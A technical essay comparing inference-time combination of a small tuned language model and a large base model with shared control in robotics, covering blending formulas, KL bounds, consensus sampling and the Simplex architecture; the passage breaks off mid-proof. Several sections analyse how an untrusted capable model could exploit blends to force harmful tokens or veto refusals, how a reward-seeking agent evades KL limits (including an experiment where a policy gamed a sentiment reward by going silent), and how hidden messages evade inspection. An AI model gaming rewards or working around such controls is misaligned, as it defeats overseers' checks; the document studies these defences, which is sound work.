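# Sharing control between a small aligned model and a large unaligned model at inference

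## The problem and its parallel in robotics

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its developers then usually tune it with worked examples and human ratings until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines harmful requests. In inference-time alignment, a smaller model that has already been tuned this way runs beside an untuned large model, and the two jointly determine each word of the output. Robotics researchers have studied a similar arrangement, called shared control, since the 1960s. In shared control, a person and an automatic controller jointly determine what a machine does.

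*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) paired Llama-2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had tuned for conversation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the large model alone answered 10.0% correctly and the small one 25.5%. Together they reached 46.2%, close to the 48.5% scored by the large model's own tuned version. One example suggests why. The problem was to find how many students miss the cut when 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a team and 26 are called back. The large model immediately answered 21. When a tuned 13-billion-parameter model supplied a few of the words, among them "So, let's", the same large model worked through the steps and reached 17, the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, adding the small partner lowered the large model's score from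 78.3% to 75.9%.

### Generating text one token at a time

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. A program picks one token from it, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, which Fei and colleagues used throughout, the program always picks the most probable token. In decision theory terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation.

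Every language model takes in text and outputs a probability distribution over the next token, so a program can give two models the same text and apply a rule to both distributions to choose the token. The program then adds that token to the text for both models, so a few words at the start of an answer can change everything after them, as in the basketball problem. The two models need a common unit of text. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, combined models that share a vocabulary, while Fei and colleagues passed whole words from one model to the other.

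One reason to share control at inference is that tuning large models takes a lot of computing. Developers must repeat it for every size of every new model family, and Fei and colleagues cite 11,776 hours on H100 chips for a single stage of tuning one 405-billion-parameter model. Another reason is that some companies keep a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, private, so outsiders cannot tune the model freely. Liu and colleagues needed only the model's output scores, called logits. They calculated the difference between the logits of a small tuned model and those of its untuned version, then added it to the large model's logits. They also applied a restricted form of this method to GPT-3.5, using only the five highest log probabilities at each step. Fei and colleagues used the small model only at tokens where the large model's top probability fell below a threshold.

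This approach rests on the premise that tuning mostly changes the form of an answer, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. If so, a small model can supply the form. The premise fits the chat models of 2023 better than later ones, because developers now also use tuning to improve mathematics and coding. Fei and colleagues list this as an open question for their method.

### Shared control from Goertz to policy blending

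In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues asked people to pick up a bite of food with a fork on a robot arm. The joystick had only two axes, so users had to switch among three control modes to make all the necessary motions. The person knew which bite to take but could not easily steer the arm to it, while the robot could compute a good motion to any bite but had no direct information about which one the person wanted. An assistant that waited until it was confident of the goal needed 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold, and helped for only 31% of the time on average.

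*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) traces such assistance to 1963, when the engineer Raymond Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's input was imprecise. Virtual fixtures followed three decades later. *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance* (Rosenberg, 1992) used simulated forces and sounds to guide the operator, much as a ruler guides a hand drawing a straight line. Eight subjects in an upper-body exoskeleton steered a distant robot arm to put pegs into holes, and the best fixtures raised their performance by as much as 70%. These fixtures acted on the operator's senses, while later versions altered the command itself, for instance by projecting it onto a fixed path. Other systems pushed the robot away from obstacles with an artificial repulsive force,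 or took over completely once the hand was near its target.

Dragan and Srinivasa showed that one formula covers all of these:

action = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the user's input, the position the user is asking the robot to move to next. P is the position the robot's own policy would choose, usually by predicting the user's goal from their movements and then planning how to get there. The robot's share, α, ranges from 0, where the robot adds nothing to the user's input, to 1, where it ignores the user. Suppose the user pushes the hand 10 cm straight ahead while the robot's policy calls for 10 cm ahead and 4 cm to the left. With α at 0.25, the hand moves 10 cm ahead and 1 cm to the left.

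The rule that sets α is called arbitration, and α can vary. In one version it grows with the robot's confidence, which Dragan and Srinivasa computed as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. In a takeover near the target, α jumps from 0 to 1. Their journal article *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) concludes from a user study that the right α depends on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and who the user is.

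Some researchers would not count the takeover as shared control. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) keeps Sheridan and Verplank's older distinction between sharing control, where human and computer are active at the same time, and trading it, where they take turns, and counts only the first as shared control. A wider definition that includes trading is more convenient for language models, because several methods leave whole tokens to one model or the other. Robotics research also supports this wider usage. The survey *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) defines arbitration as the policy for blending or switching between user and machine. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) still describes continuous blending as a common formulation.

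Papers attach α to different parties, which invites mistakes. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, average the distributions of two language models and give α to the aligned one, so an α of 0.7 favours the aligned model in their work and the robot in Dragan and Srinivasa's. From here on, the authority weight w is always the share of the party that stands for the right goal, meaning the human or the aligned model. In Dragan and Srinivasa's formula w = 1 − α, and in that of Gan and colleagues w = α:

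robot: action = wU + (1 − w)P

language models: p(token) = w · p_aligned(token) + (1 − w) · p_capable(token)

Choosing w is the hard part. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) simulated a robot that followed a recorded path while a program acting as the operator steered away from obstacles. The smallest w that prevented a collision was 0.9 in one scene and 0.4 in another, though the scenes differed only in how far an obstacle had moved from its original place.

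### The correspondence and where it breaks

The aligned model takes the person's place in the comparison, and the capable model takes the robot's.

| Robot arm | Two language models |
|---|---|
| Person at the joystick | Aligned model (small, tuned) |
| Robot's controller | Capable model (large, untuned) |
| Joystick command, U | Aligned model's token proposal |
| Robot's planned motion, P | Capable model's next-token distribution |
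| Position of the arm | Text so far |
| The bite of food the person wants | A helpful and harmless answer |

Gan and colleagues ask how much pressure to put on a capable but unaligned model without destroying its capabilities. A roboticist faces a similar question when setting α, but the parallel is inexact in three ways.

The most serious difference concerns the goal. In robotics the person decides the goal, so if they want the carrot, a robot that heads for the melon is wrong. A small aligned model only approximates what its developers and users want. Fei and colleagues measured part of this gap by comparing small and large tuned models at the positions where tuning matters most, which they defined as those where the large tuned model's first choice ranked below third for its untuned version. On GSM8K, that first choice was among the small model's top three at 82.6% of such positions for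 the Llama 2 models, but at only 38.0% for another family, OLMo. Gan and colleagues add that the small model may struggle at the same positions as the large one. In their example, the small model supplies a plus sign where the sum needs a minus, and the error carries through the rest of the solution. Giving the human more weight in robotics favours the right goal, even if the motion is clumsy, but a higher w for a small model may not favour what its developers and users want.

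People also adapt to the assistant. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, start from their earlier finding that users explore how the assistance behaves, reason about it and change their inputs to get what they want. Some users worked out how to stop the arm between two goals by keeping the system's goal estimate balanced, although it offered no command for that. A language model with fixed weights does not adapt in this way. Its distribution for the next word depends on the text so far, regardless of which model wrote it. Assumptions about the operator that fail for people may therefore hold exactly for a model, which makes the analysis easier, but the model will not adapt to compensate for a badly chosen w.

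Finally, a program can average motions but not tokens. Halfway between two arm positions is a third position, though not always a safe one. Javdani and colleagues point out that blending two decisions that would each succeed can end in catastrophic failure. There is no token halfway between "yes" and "no", so a program can average only the probabilities and must then pick a single token. That token can be one that neither model ranked first. Suppose the aligned model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the capable model gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With w at 0.5, the averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so B has the highest probability.

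### What "unaligned" means, and the test

In this literature, the large "unaligned" model is nearly always a base model, which has only been pretrained and continues text in whatever way its training data make likely. For example, when asked how many slices of apple three people ate, Llama-2-70b gave a wrong total and then began to write out the question again. Fei and colleagues say in a footnote that by alignment they mainly mean following instructions, as opposed to conforming to human values. Base models do produce harmful text. Liu and colleagues found that untuned Llama 2 models gave toxic continuations 67–70% of the time on ToxiGen, a test built around hateful statements. But these models were imitating the prompt, and no experiment of this kind shows what would happen if the large model pursued its own aims and worked against the small one. The arithmetic also doesn't require the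 small model to be aligned, and Fei and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to steer a large model with a small harmful one.

The test here is whether a combination beats the better of its two parties acting alone. Beating the capable model alone is too easy, since a model that ignores instructions scores badly on any benchmark that depends on them. Evaluations in robotics have a similar weakness. Abbink and colleagues observe that designers have conventionally compared shared control with manual control, and describe the usual approach to evaluation, including their own, as rather self-confirming.

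The better party can change from task to task. In the opening example, the small model is better on GSM8K and the large one on ARC-Challenge, so the pair passes on GSM8K but fails on ARC-Challenge. A user who cannot tell in advance which model suits a question may care more about the average. Over eleven benchmarks, the pair averages 57.9%, against 42.5% for the small model and 33.8% for the large one. Newer models can also pass. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B with logit offsets from a pair of one-billion-parameter models consistently outperformed both the base model and the small tuned one.

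A common alternative measure is the share of the gap closed, which is the combination's gain over the large base model divided by the gain from tuning that model directly. This measure can overstate the benefit of combining models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, the 70-billion-parameter base model that Liu and colleagues tested had a win rate of 3.7%, and its tuned version had 90.4%. Their combination reached 88.0%, which closes 97% of the gap, but the small tuned model reached 82.5% on its own, which closes 91%.

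On programming tasks, the steered model did better than the large base model but worse than the small code model alone. On CodexEval, a test of writing Python functions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 33.7% by itself and 65.7% when steered by a 7-billion-parameter code model, while the code model alone scored 68.9%.

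## Ways to combine two policies and what each guarantees

Averaging two next-token distributions, as Gan and colleagues do, is only one way to combine them. A program can also multiply them, or leave each token entirely to one model. The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of w, because it determines which tokens either model can force into the text and which it can keep out. The weighted average defined earlier is the linear blend. The other two rules are:

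geometric blend: p(token) = p_aligned(token)^w · p_capable(token)^(1 − w) / Z

switching: p(token) = p_aligned(token) if the gate is open, and p_capable(token) if it is closed

Z is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The geometric blend is a weighted average of the two models' logits, followed by softmax. The logit offset also adds logits, which multiplies probabilities. The gate is a test that the program applies at each token, such as Fei and colleagues' probability threshold.

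Switching is a linear blend in which w can only be 0 or 1. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) treats it this way for a person and a robot. Switching at random can also reproduce a linear blend with any w between 0 and 1. If the program chooses the small model with probability w at each token, and the large model otherwise, and then samples from the chosen model, each token has exactly the same probability as under the blend. Sampling from a linear blend therefore amounts to letting the large model write a random share of the tokens, 1 − w on average, by itself.

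### What each blend minimises

Each blend is the best possible compromise under one measure of how far apart two distributions are. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q can change its value. Suppose P never produces a certain token, while Q produces it 1% of the time and otherwise produces tokens in the same proportions as P. Then D(P‖Q) is about 0.01 nats, because everything P produces is almost as likely under Q, but D(Q‖P) is infinite, because Q sometimes produces a token that is impossible under P.

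A blend q should be close to both models, so a natural aim is to minimise a weighted sum of two divergences. The two possible orders lead to the two blends:

the linear blend minimises w · D(p_aligned‖q) + (1 − w) · D(p_capable‖q)

the geometric blend minimises w · D(q‖p_aligned) + (1 − w) · D(q‖p_capable)

The proof for the geometric blend expands the logarithms, which turns the sum into D(q‖p_geometric) − log Z. Z does not depend on q, so the sum is smallest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q is the geometric blend. For the linear blend, the sum becomes D(p_linear‖q) plus a constant that grows with the disagreement between the models. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) states both identities and calls them classical. Papers disagree on whether to call the geometric blend's direction of divergence "forward",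 as in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), or "reverse", as in *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026).

Because of this difference in direction, the linear blend covers everything either model might produce, while the geometric blend keeps to tokens that both give meaningful probability. The linear blend's sum heavily penalizes q for giving almost no probability to a token that either model uses, and the geometric blend's sum heavily penalizes q for using a token that either model nearly rules out. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, liken the linear blend to a logical OR and the geometric blend to a logical AND.

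### A compromise that neither model ranked first

Suppose there are three possible next tokens, and the models rank them in opposite orders.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Capable model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Linear blend, w = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Geometric blend, w = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

For the geometric blend, options A and C each score √(0.6 × 0.1), or about 0.245, and B scores 0.3. Dividing by their sum, 0.79, gives the last row. The linear blend leaves A and C tied for first, whereas the geometric blend puts B first, although neither model did. This holds for any w between about 0.39 and 0.61.

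A linear blend can also pick the middle option, but less often. At equal weights, B's probability has to exceed the arithmetic mean of 0.6 and 0.1, which is 0.35, for the linear blend to pick it. For the geometric blend, it only has to exceed their geometric mean, 0.245. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers.

Whether B is a good choice depends on where the probabilities come from. If the options are three candidate answers to a sum, with no prior reason to favour any of them, and each model's probabilities come from separate and equally reliable evidence, then it is correct to multiply the probabilities. The products are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, so B is the most likely answer, at 43%. If one model has better information about the question, its first choice is better than the compromise. A compromise can also be worse than both first choices. When A and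 C are two sound ways to begin a proof, a token ranked halfway between them may not begin either one.

The result of a linear blend also depends on whether the program removes banned tokens before or after blending. Suppose a filter bans option A. If the program filters both models and then blends them, B leads C by 0.54 to 0.46. If it blends first, C leads B by the same margin. The geometric blend gives B 0.55 in either order. *Information from coincidences* (2026) describes the geometric blend as the only pooling rule consistent with Bayesian updating, meaning that updating both distributions on new evidence and then blending them gives the same result as blending first and then updating. Removing banned tokens is a simple update of this kind, since it sets some probabilities to zero and rescales the rest.

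Both blends have a modest accuracy guarantee. Razafindralambo and colleagues proved that, at equal weights, either blend gives any outcome a log probability at least as high as the average of the two models' log probabilities. If A is the right token in the example, this average corresponds to a probability of 0.245. The linear blend gives A 0.35 and the geometric blend 0.31, but the aligned model alone gives it 0.6. So the guarantee limits the damage from relying on the wrong model, but a blend can still be less accurate than the better model.

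A linear blend can never give the right token more probability than the better model does, because an average cannot exceed the larger of two numbers. But it can be more likely than either model to get a whole answer right if the models are good at different tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the aligned model gives the right token probability 0.9 and then 0.1, while the capable model gives it 0.1 and then 0.9. Either model alone completes the answer with probability 0.09. A linear blend at w = 0.5 gives each right token 0.5 and completes the answer with probability 0.25. Switching has no guarantee of its own because its result depends on the gate. It would complete the answer with probability 0.81 if the gate always chose the better model for each token, and 0.01 if it always chose the worse.

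### How much harm a linear blend lets through

As a safety measure, linear blending has a firm limit. Both terms of the weighted sum are zero or more, so the total is at least as large as the capable model's term:

p(harmful token) ≥ (1 − w) · p_capable(harmful token)

Suppose a blend averages the two models' token probabilities, with weight w on the aligned model and 1 − w on the capable one. A harmful token's probability is then at least 1 − w times what the capable model assigns it, even if the aligned model assigns it zero. If w is 0.8 and the capable model assigns the token 0.05, the blend produces it with a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. At 0.01 for each of 200 independent opportunities in a long answer, the chance of at least one harmful token is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a w of about 0.999, which leaves the capable model almost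 no influence.

Real opportunities depend on one another because both models read the text so far. A harmful token can make another harmful token more likely, or the aligned model can steer the answer away from harm. The calculation also assumes that the program samples tokens. Greedy decoding never picks a token at 1% if another is more likely. But if the capable model gives a harmful token a probability of 1, that adds 0.2 to the token's probability in the blend, and greedy decoding picks it wherever the aligned model's most likely token has a probability below 0.25.

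A geometric blend has no such floor. Suppose the aligned model detects the danger and gives the harmful token a probability of one in a million. If w is still 0.8 and the capable model gives the token a probability of 0.05, the product is about 0.000009. The chance of at least one harmful token in 200 opportunities then falls to about 0.2%, ignoring the rescaling, which would raise it slightly. This is close to a veto, but never a complete one, because softmax does not produce exact zeros.

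The protection depends on the small model giving harmful tokens a low probability. If it gives the same token a probability of 0.02, perhaps because the danger lies in a chemical name that was rare in its training data, the product is about 0.024 and the chance of sampling the token at least once in 200 opportunities exceeds 99%. The linear blend does about as badly. A small model is most likely to miss harm in specialised subjects, where a large model's knowledge is also most useful.

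The capable model can also veto tokens, including refusals. If a user asks for something dangerous, the aligned model might give a token that opens a refusal a probability of 0.9 and one that opens a compliant answer 0.05. A base model that has seen few refusals might give the refusal one in a million and the compliant opening 0.5. At w = 0.8, the products are 0.058 for the refusal and 0.079 for compliance, so the geometric blend makes compliance more likely. The linear blend gives the refusal 0.72 and compliance 0.14. Its floor also applies to the aligned model's tokens, so each keeps at least w times its original probability.

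### Staying close to a trusted policy

These figures assume that the capable model, like a base model, has no aims of its own and only happens to give some harmful tokens a moderate probability. A model that did have aims could do much more harm under the same formulas. In a linear blend at w = 0.8, it could put all its probability on one harmful token at a moment of its choosing, and sampling would produce that token at least 20% of the time.

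The geometric blend is even easier to exploit. If the aligned model gives a harmful token a probability of one in a million and a safe token 0.9, the harmful token still has the larger product when the capable model gives it nearly 1 and the safe token less than about 10⁻²⁴. The capable model can therefore nearly veto the safe alternatives. Setting a minimum for each model's probabilities could prevent this, but the plain formula doesn't include one. Razafindralambo and colleagues call this kind of pooling pessimistic and even dictatorial.

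A linear blend stays close to the aligned model in one direction. Each of the aligned model's tokens keeps at least w times its probability, so D(p_aligned‖blend) is at most −log w, which is 0.22 nats at w = 0.8. This bound does little to rule out harm, because at that weight a token that the aligned model never produces can still appear in a fifth of the blend's samples.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that limiting divergence in the other direction can also fail. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and developers commonly limit D(trained‖base), the trained policy's divergence from a base policy. This order is more cautious because an action that is impossible under the base policy remains impossible. But the base policy only predicts what trusted people would do, and it may give a small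 probability to an action they never take because it has no grounds to rule it out. A trained policy identical to the base policy would then have zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted people.

Their main theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent could exploit this. The base policy in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian predictor, which keeps every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

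1. For every hypothesis there is a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and seeks reward from then on.
2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, so the predictor starts with less belief in it, by a factor of at most two for each extra bit.
3. No past data can separate the twins, because they differ only after the new event. The predictor must therefore keep some belief that people would start to seek reward at that point.
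4. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the twin. It pays a limited cost in divergence for the change, however long it goes on afterwards.

If, for example, the extra instructions took 20 bits, the twin would keep at least a millionth of the original's weight, and the agent would use at most about 14 nats in total. More training data helps little, because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex only extremely slowly. Limiting the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward gain probability, even when the base policy imitates the trusted one perfectly.

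Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mistral's base model Mixtral-8x7B. One copy of the model wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and was rewarded when a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies, also written by Mixtral, as positive. Each episode had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the base model. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student then wrote nothing back, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. Starting the silence used up some of the budget, but continuing it used little more. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the base model's transcripts won 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher's and 84.7% with the 10-nat teacher's. In longer episodes, the share of empty replies stayed about the same under the smaller budget and rose under the larger one, though the average divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues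 therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation, because a limit that looks strict per token can permit a complete change of behaviour.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push a predictive model into simple behaviour that people would not show. It did not test whether reward-seeking policies are simple, which the theorem also requires, and the theorem's ideal predictor is impossible to compute. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) separately argues that a KL penalty does not fix a reward with heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are not rare enough to ignore. Neither work combines two models at inference, but a small aligned model also only approximates what its developers would approve, and it gives some probability to nearly every answer. A capable model with other aims could look for harmful answers that the small model has failed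 to rule out.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary predictor with a pessimistic one, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the policy asks a person for help. If the two rows of the three-option example were the two plausible hypotheses, the minimums would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy would ask for help half the time. If one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the trusted people, a policy that stays within a KL budget of the pessimistic predictor also stays within the same budget of those people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic predictor for a language model.

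### Consensus sampling

A similar minimum gives a much stronger guarantee when the program can decline to answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the probabilities of complete answers, which a program gets by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens. With two models, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose one of the models at random and let it write a complete answer.
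2. Compute the answer's probability under each model. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the smaller of the two divided by their average.
3. If the answer is rejected, try again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

In each round, the probability of generating a particular answer is the average of the two models' probabilities for it. Multiplying that average by the acceptance probability gives the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which cannot exceed the aligned model's. Over at most R rounds, the chance that the procedure outputs a harmful answer is therefore at most R times the chance that the aligned model would produce one alone. If the aligned model's chance is one in a million and R is 10, the bound is one in 100,000, whatever the unaligned model does. The procedure can be run without defining harm or identifying which model is aligned.

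The general version takes k models, of which at least s are safe, and replaces the smaller probability with the average of the s smallest probabilities. Its risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Kalai and colleagues designed it for harms that inspection provably cannot detect, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. The model that hid the message gives that exact image a far higher probability than the other models, so comparing their probabilities can expose the harm.

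The test of consensus sampling used three image sources, all based on Janus-Pro-7B. Two were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%. The test also favoured agreement, because the two safe sources were the same model.

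The main difficulty with language models is that they may agree too little. After R rounds, the procedure abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is now the overlap between the two models. To calculate it, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible answer and add these up. In the three-option example Z is 0.5, so three rounds would leave a 12.5% chance of abstaining. But overlap shrinks quickly as answers get longer. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds their geometric mean, so if the models disagreed as much as in the example on each of 20 tokens, their overlap would be at most 0.79²⁰, or about 0.9%. The procedure would then abstain more than 90% of the time, even with ten rounds. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They expect the method to suit short or tightly constrained answers better, such as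 yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

The rate of abstention is bounded only when a majority of the models is safe and those safe models overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or about 12% after 20 rounds. A pair of one aligned model and one capable model has a safe majority only if both are safe. The bound on risk still holds for the pair, but a hostile capable model could make the program abstain every time.

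The method also reduces capability. An answer is likely to pass only if both models give it a similar probability, so a correct proof that the small model would almost never write will almost never pass. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. But the reason for adding a capable model was to get answers that the small model cannot produce. The method can lower accuracy on ordinary questions too. If A is the right option in the three-option example, rescaling the minimums gives it a probability of 0.2, below the 0.245 that both blends guarantee.

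The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time, so risk can build up over repeated use. It helps little against a prompt that makes all the models misbehave, and Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, work across many models. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to reduce abstention. In one version, a program that has rejected every candidate flips a coin and, on one outcome, returns one of the candidates with the highest acceptance scores. This answers more questions, but the original proof does not cover answers returned this way.

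### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers have long faced the problem of using a powerful controller that they cannot verify. Their best-known answer is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

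Teaching slides from the University of Illinois explain the idea with a sorting exercise. A student, Joe, can write bubble sort without mistakes, but it is slow. He has only a 50% chance of getting the faster quick sort right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. Joe's best plan is to run quick sort, check whether the output is in order, and fall back on bubble sort if it is not. Checking the order of a list is much easier than sorting it, so Joe gets at least a B.

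In a physical system, the check must come before the failure, because a robot cannot undo a collision. The Simplex architecture has a complex controller, a simple safety controller and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the safety controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, given the system's momentum. The decision module must switch before the system leaves this set, because waiting until the system is about to break a rule may be too late.

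*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for a delivery robot on a pavement two metres wide. A controller trained by reinforcement learning normally drives, with a conventional path-following controller as backup. At each step, the decision module predicts where the learned controller's command would take the robot. If that state lies outside the region where the conventional controller can keep the robot stable and within a metre of its path, the conventional controller takes over for at least a minimum time. In simulations, the system kept the robot safe and performed about as well as established methods.

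The guarantee requires no trust in the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) allows it to be a neural network or a human pilot. *S3A* (2012) considers a controller infected with malware, and moves the safety controller and decision module to a separate chip that the malware cannot reach. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) extends the approach to systems with random disturbances, where it guarantees a minimum probability of safety. Simplex is the only arrangement here that can use the full ability of a well-behaved untrusted controller and still bound the harm if it misbehaves.

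The authority w is 0 while the complex controller is in charge and jumps to 1 when the safety controller takes over. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces this jump with gradually changing weights to avoid sudden transitions. However, a proof about the safety controller acting alone does not automatically cover a mixture of the two controllers. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, also point out that existing designs for the backup controller set no real-time deadline for bringing the system back on course.

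A language-model version would let the capable model write until the text was about to become unrecoverable, then hand over to the aligned model. Nobody has verified a small language model the way engineers verify a path-following controller, but a fixed refusal message could serve as the safety controller because people can check it by reading it. A program can also withhold the text until the answer is complete and discard it if necessary, which a robot cannot do with its movements. The decision module is harder to build. Joe can check a sorted list and a robot can measure its distance from the path, but no comparable test determines whether an answer is harmful. For the hidden messages that concern Kalai and colleagues, no test of the output alone can determine this.

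### Verified probabilities for a blended strategy

Engineers can prove how safe a blend is when they can specify the whole problem. Cubuktepe and colleagues did this for a wheelchair whose user must leave a room without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner that moves at random. They modelled the room as a Markov decision process, which lists every possible situation, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. The blend is linear, and its weight can vary between situations.

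The method first estimates the user's strategy from recorded commands, as a probability for each action in each situation. It then searches for a blended strategy that meets a required probability of success while changing the user's probabilities as little as possible. The search tries a limit on the largest change, checks whether any strategy within that limit is safe enough, and then halves the remaining range. Finally, the method derives the robot's strategy by finding the commands that produce this blend when combined with the user's.

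On an eight-by-eight grid with 2,304 possible situations, one participant's strategy reached the exit safely with a probability of 0.546. The blended strategy met the target of 0.7 while changing the probability of any action by at most about 0.03. An earlier method by some of the same researchers needed changes of up to 0.15. Small changes in the right situations can therefore make a strategy much safer, although stricter targets need larger changes. In a simulated drone patrol, the largest change rose to 0.598 when the strategy had to succeed with a probability of 0.9 and reach the next region in an expected 20 steps or fewer.

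The floor that a linear blend puts under each action's probability applies here too, with the roles reversed. If the user gives a dangerous action a probability of 0.9 and the blend must keep it at or below 0.1, the user's weight in that situation can be at most about 0.11. Cubuktepe and colleagues therefore gave the user a low weight wherever the user's strategy was unlikely to succeed. A single fixed w low enough for those situations would also take control away where the user was doing well.

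The proof depends on an accurate model of the user. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, state that the guarantee holds if the user behaves according to the estimated strategy. In the later work, it takes 1,060 demonstrations to estimate that strategy well enough to put the probability of success within 0.05 of the true value, with 99% confidence. The method assumes that the user does not adapt to the help, which fits a language model better than a person. A program can also read a language model's probabilities directly instead of estimating them.

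The same proof can't be applied to text because there are too many possible texts. The largest grid that Cubuktepe and colleagues tested had 40,000 situations and took 28 minutes to solve, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion different texts of just two tokens. The proof also requires an exact definition of failure. In the wheelchair example, failure means occupying the same square as the vacuum cleaner, and a proof about harmful text would need an equally exact definition.

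## Proofs about when blended control fails

The wheelchair proof needs a complete list of the situations that can arise, but Dragan and Srinivasa proved a weaker result that doesn't. Under linear blending, a user who is stuck can always get the robot moving again, unless the robot responds to every command with exactly the motion that cancels it. A user who can get the robot moving may still get poor help, though. Trautman later proved that linear blending is generally not the best compromise when there is more than one good way to do the task.

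### When a blend can trap the user

Let u be the motion the user asks for and p the motion the robot's policy calls for, both measured from the robot's current position. The robot then moves by

wu + (1 − w)p

and stands still if this sum is zero. If the user pushes 10 cm forward, the policy calls for 10 cm back and w is 0.5, nothing moves. Dragan and Srinivasa call a standstill inescapable if the sum stays at zero whatever the user does next, even though the robot may respond to each push with a different p and a different w. Their proof has two cases:

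1. For at least one push, the robot leaves the user in full control, so w = 1. The robot then moves by u, which is not zero, and the user has escaped.
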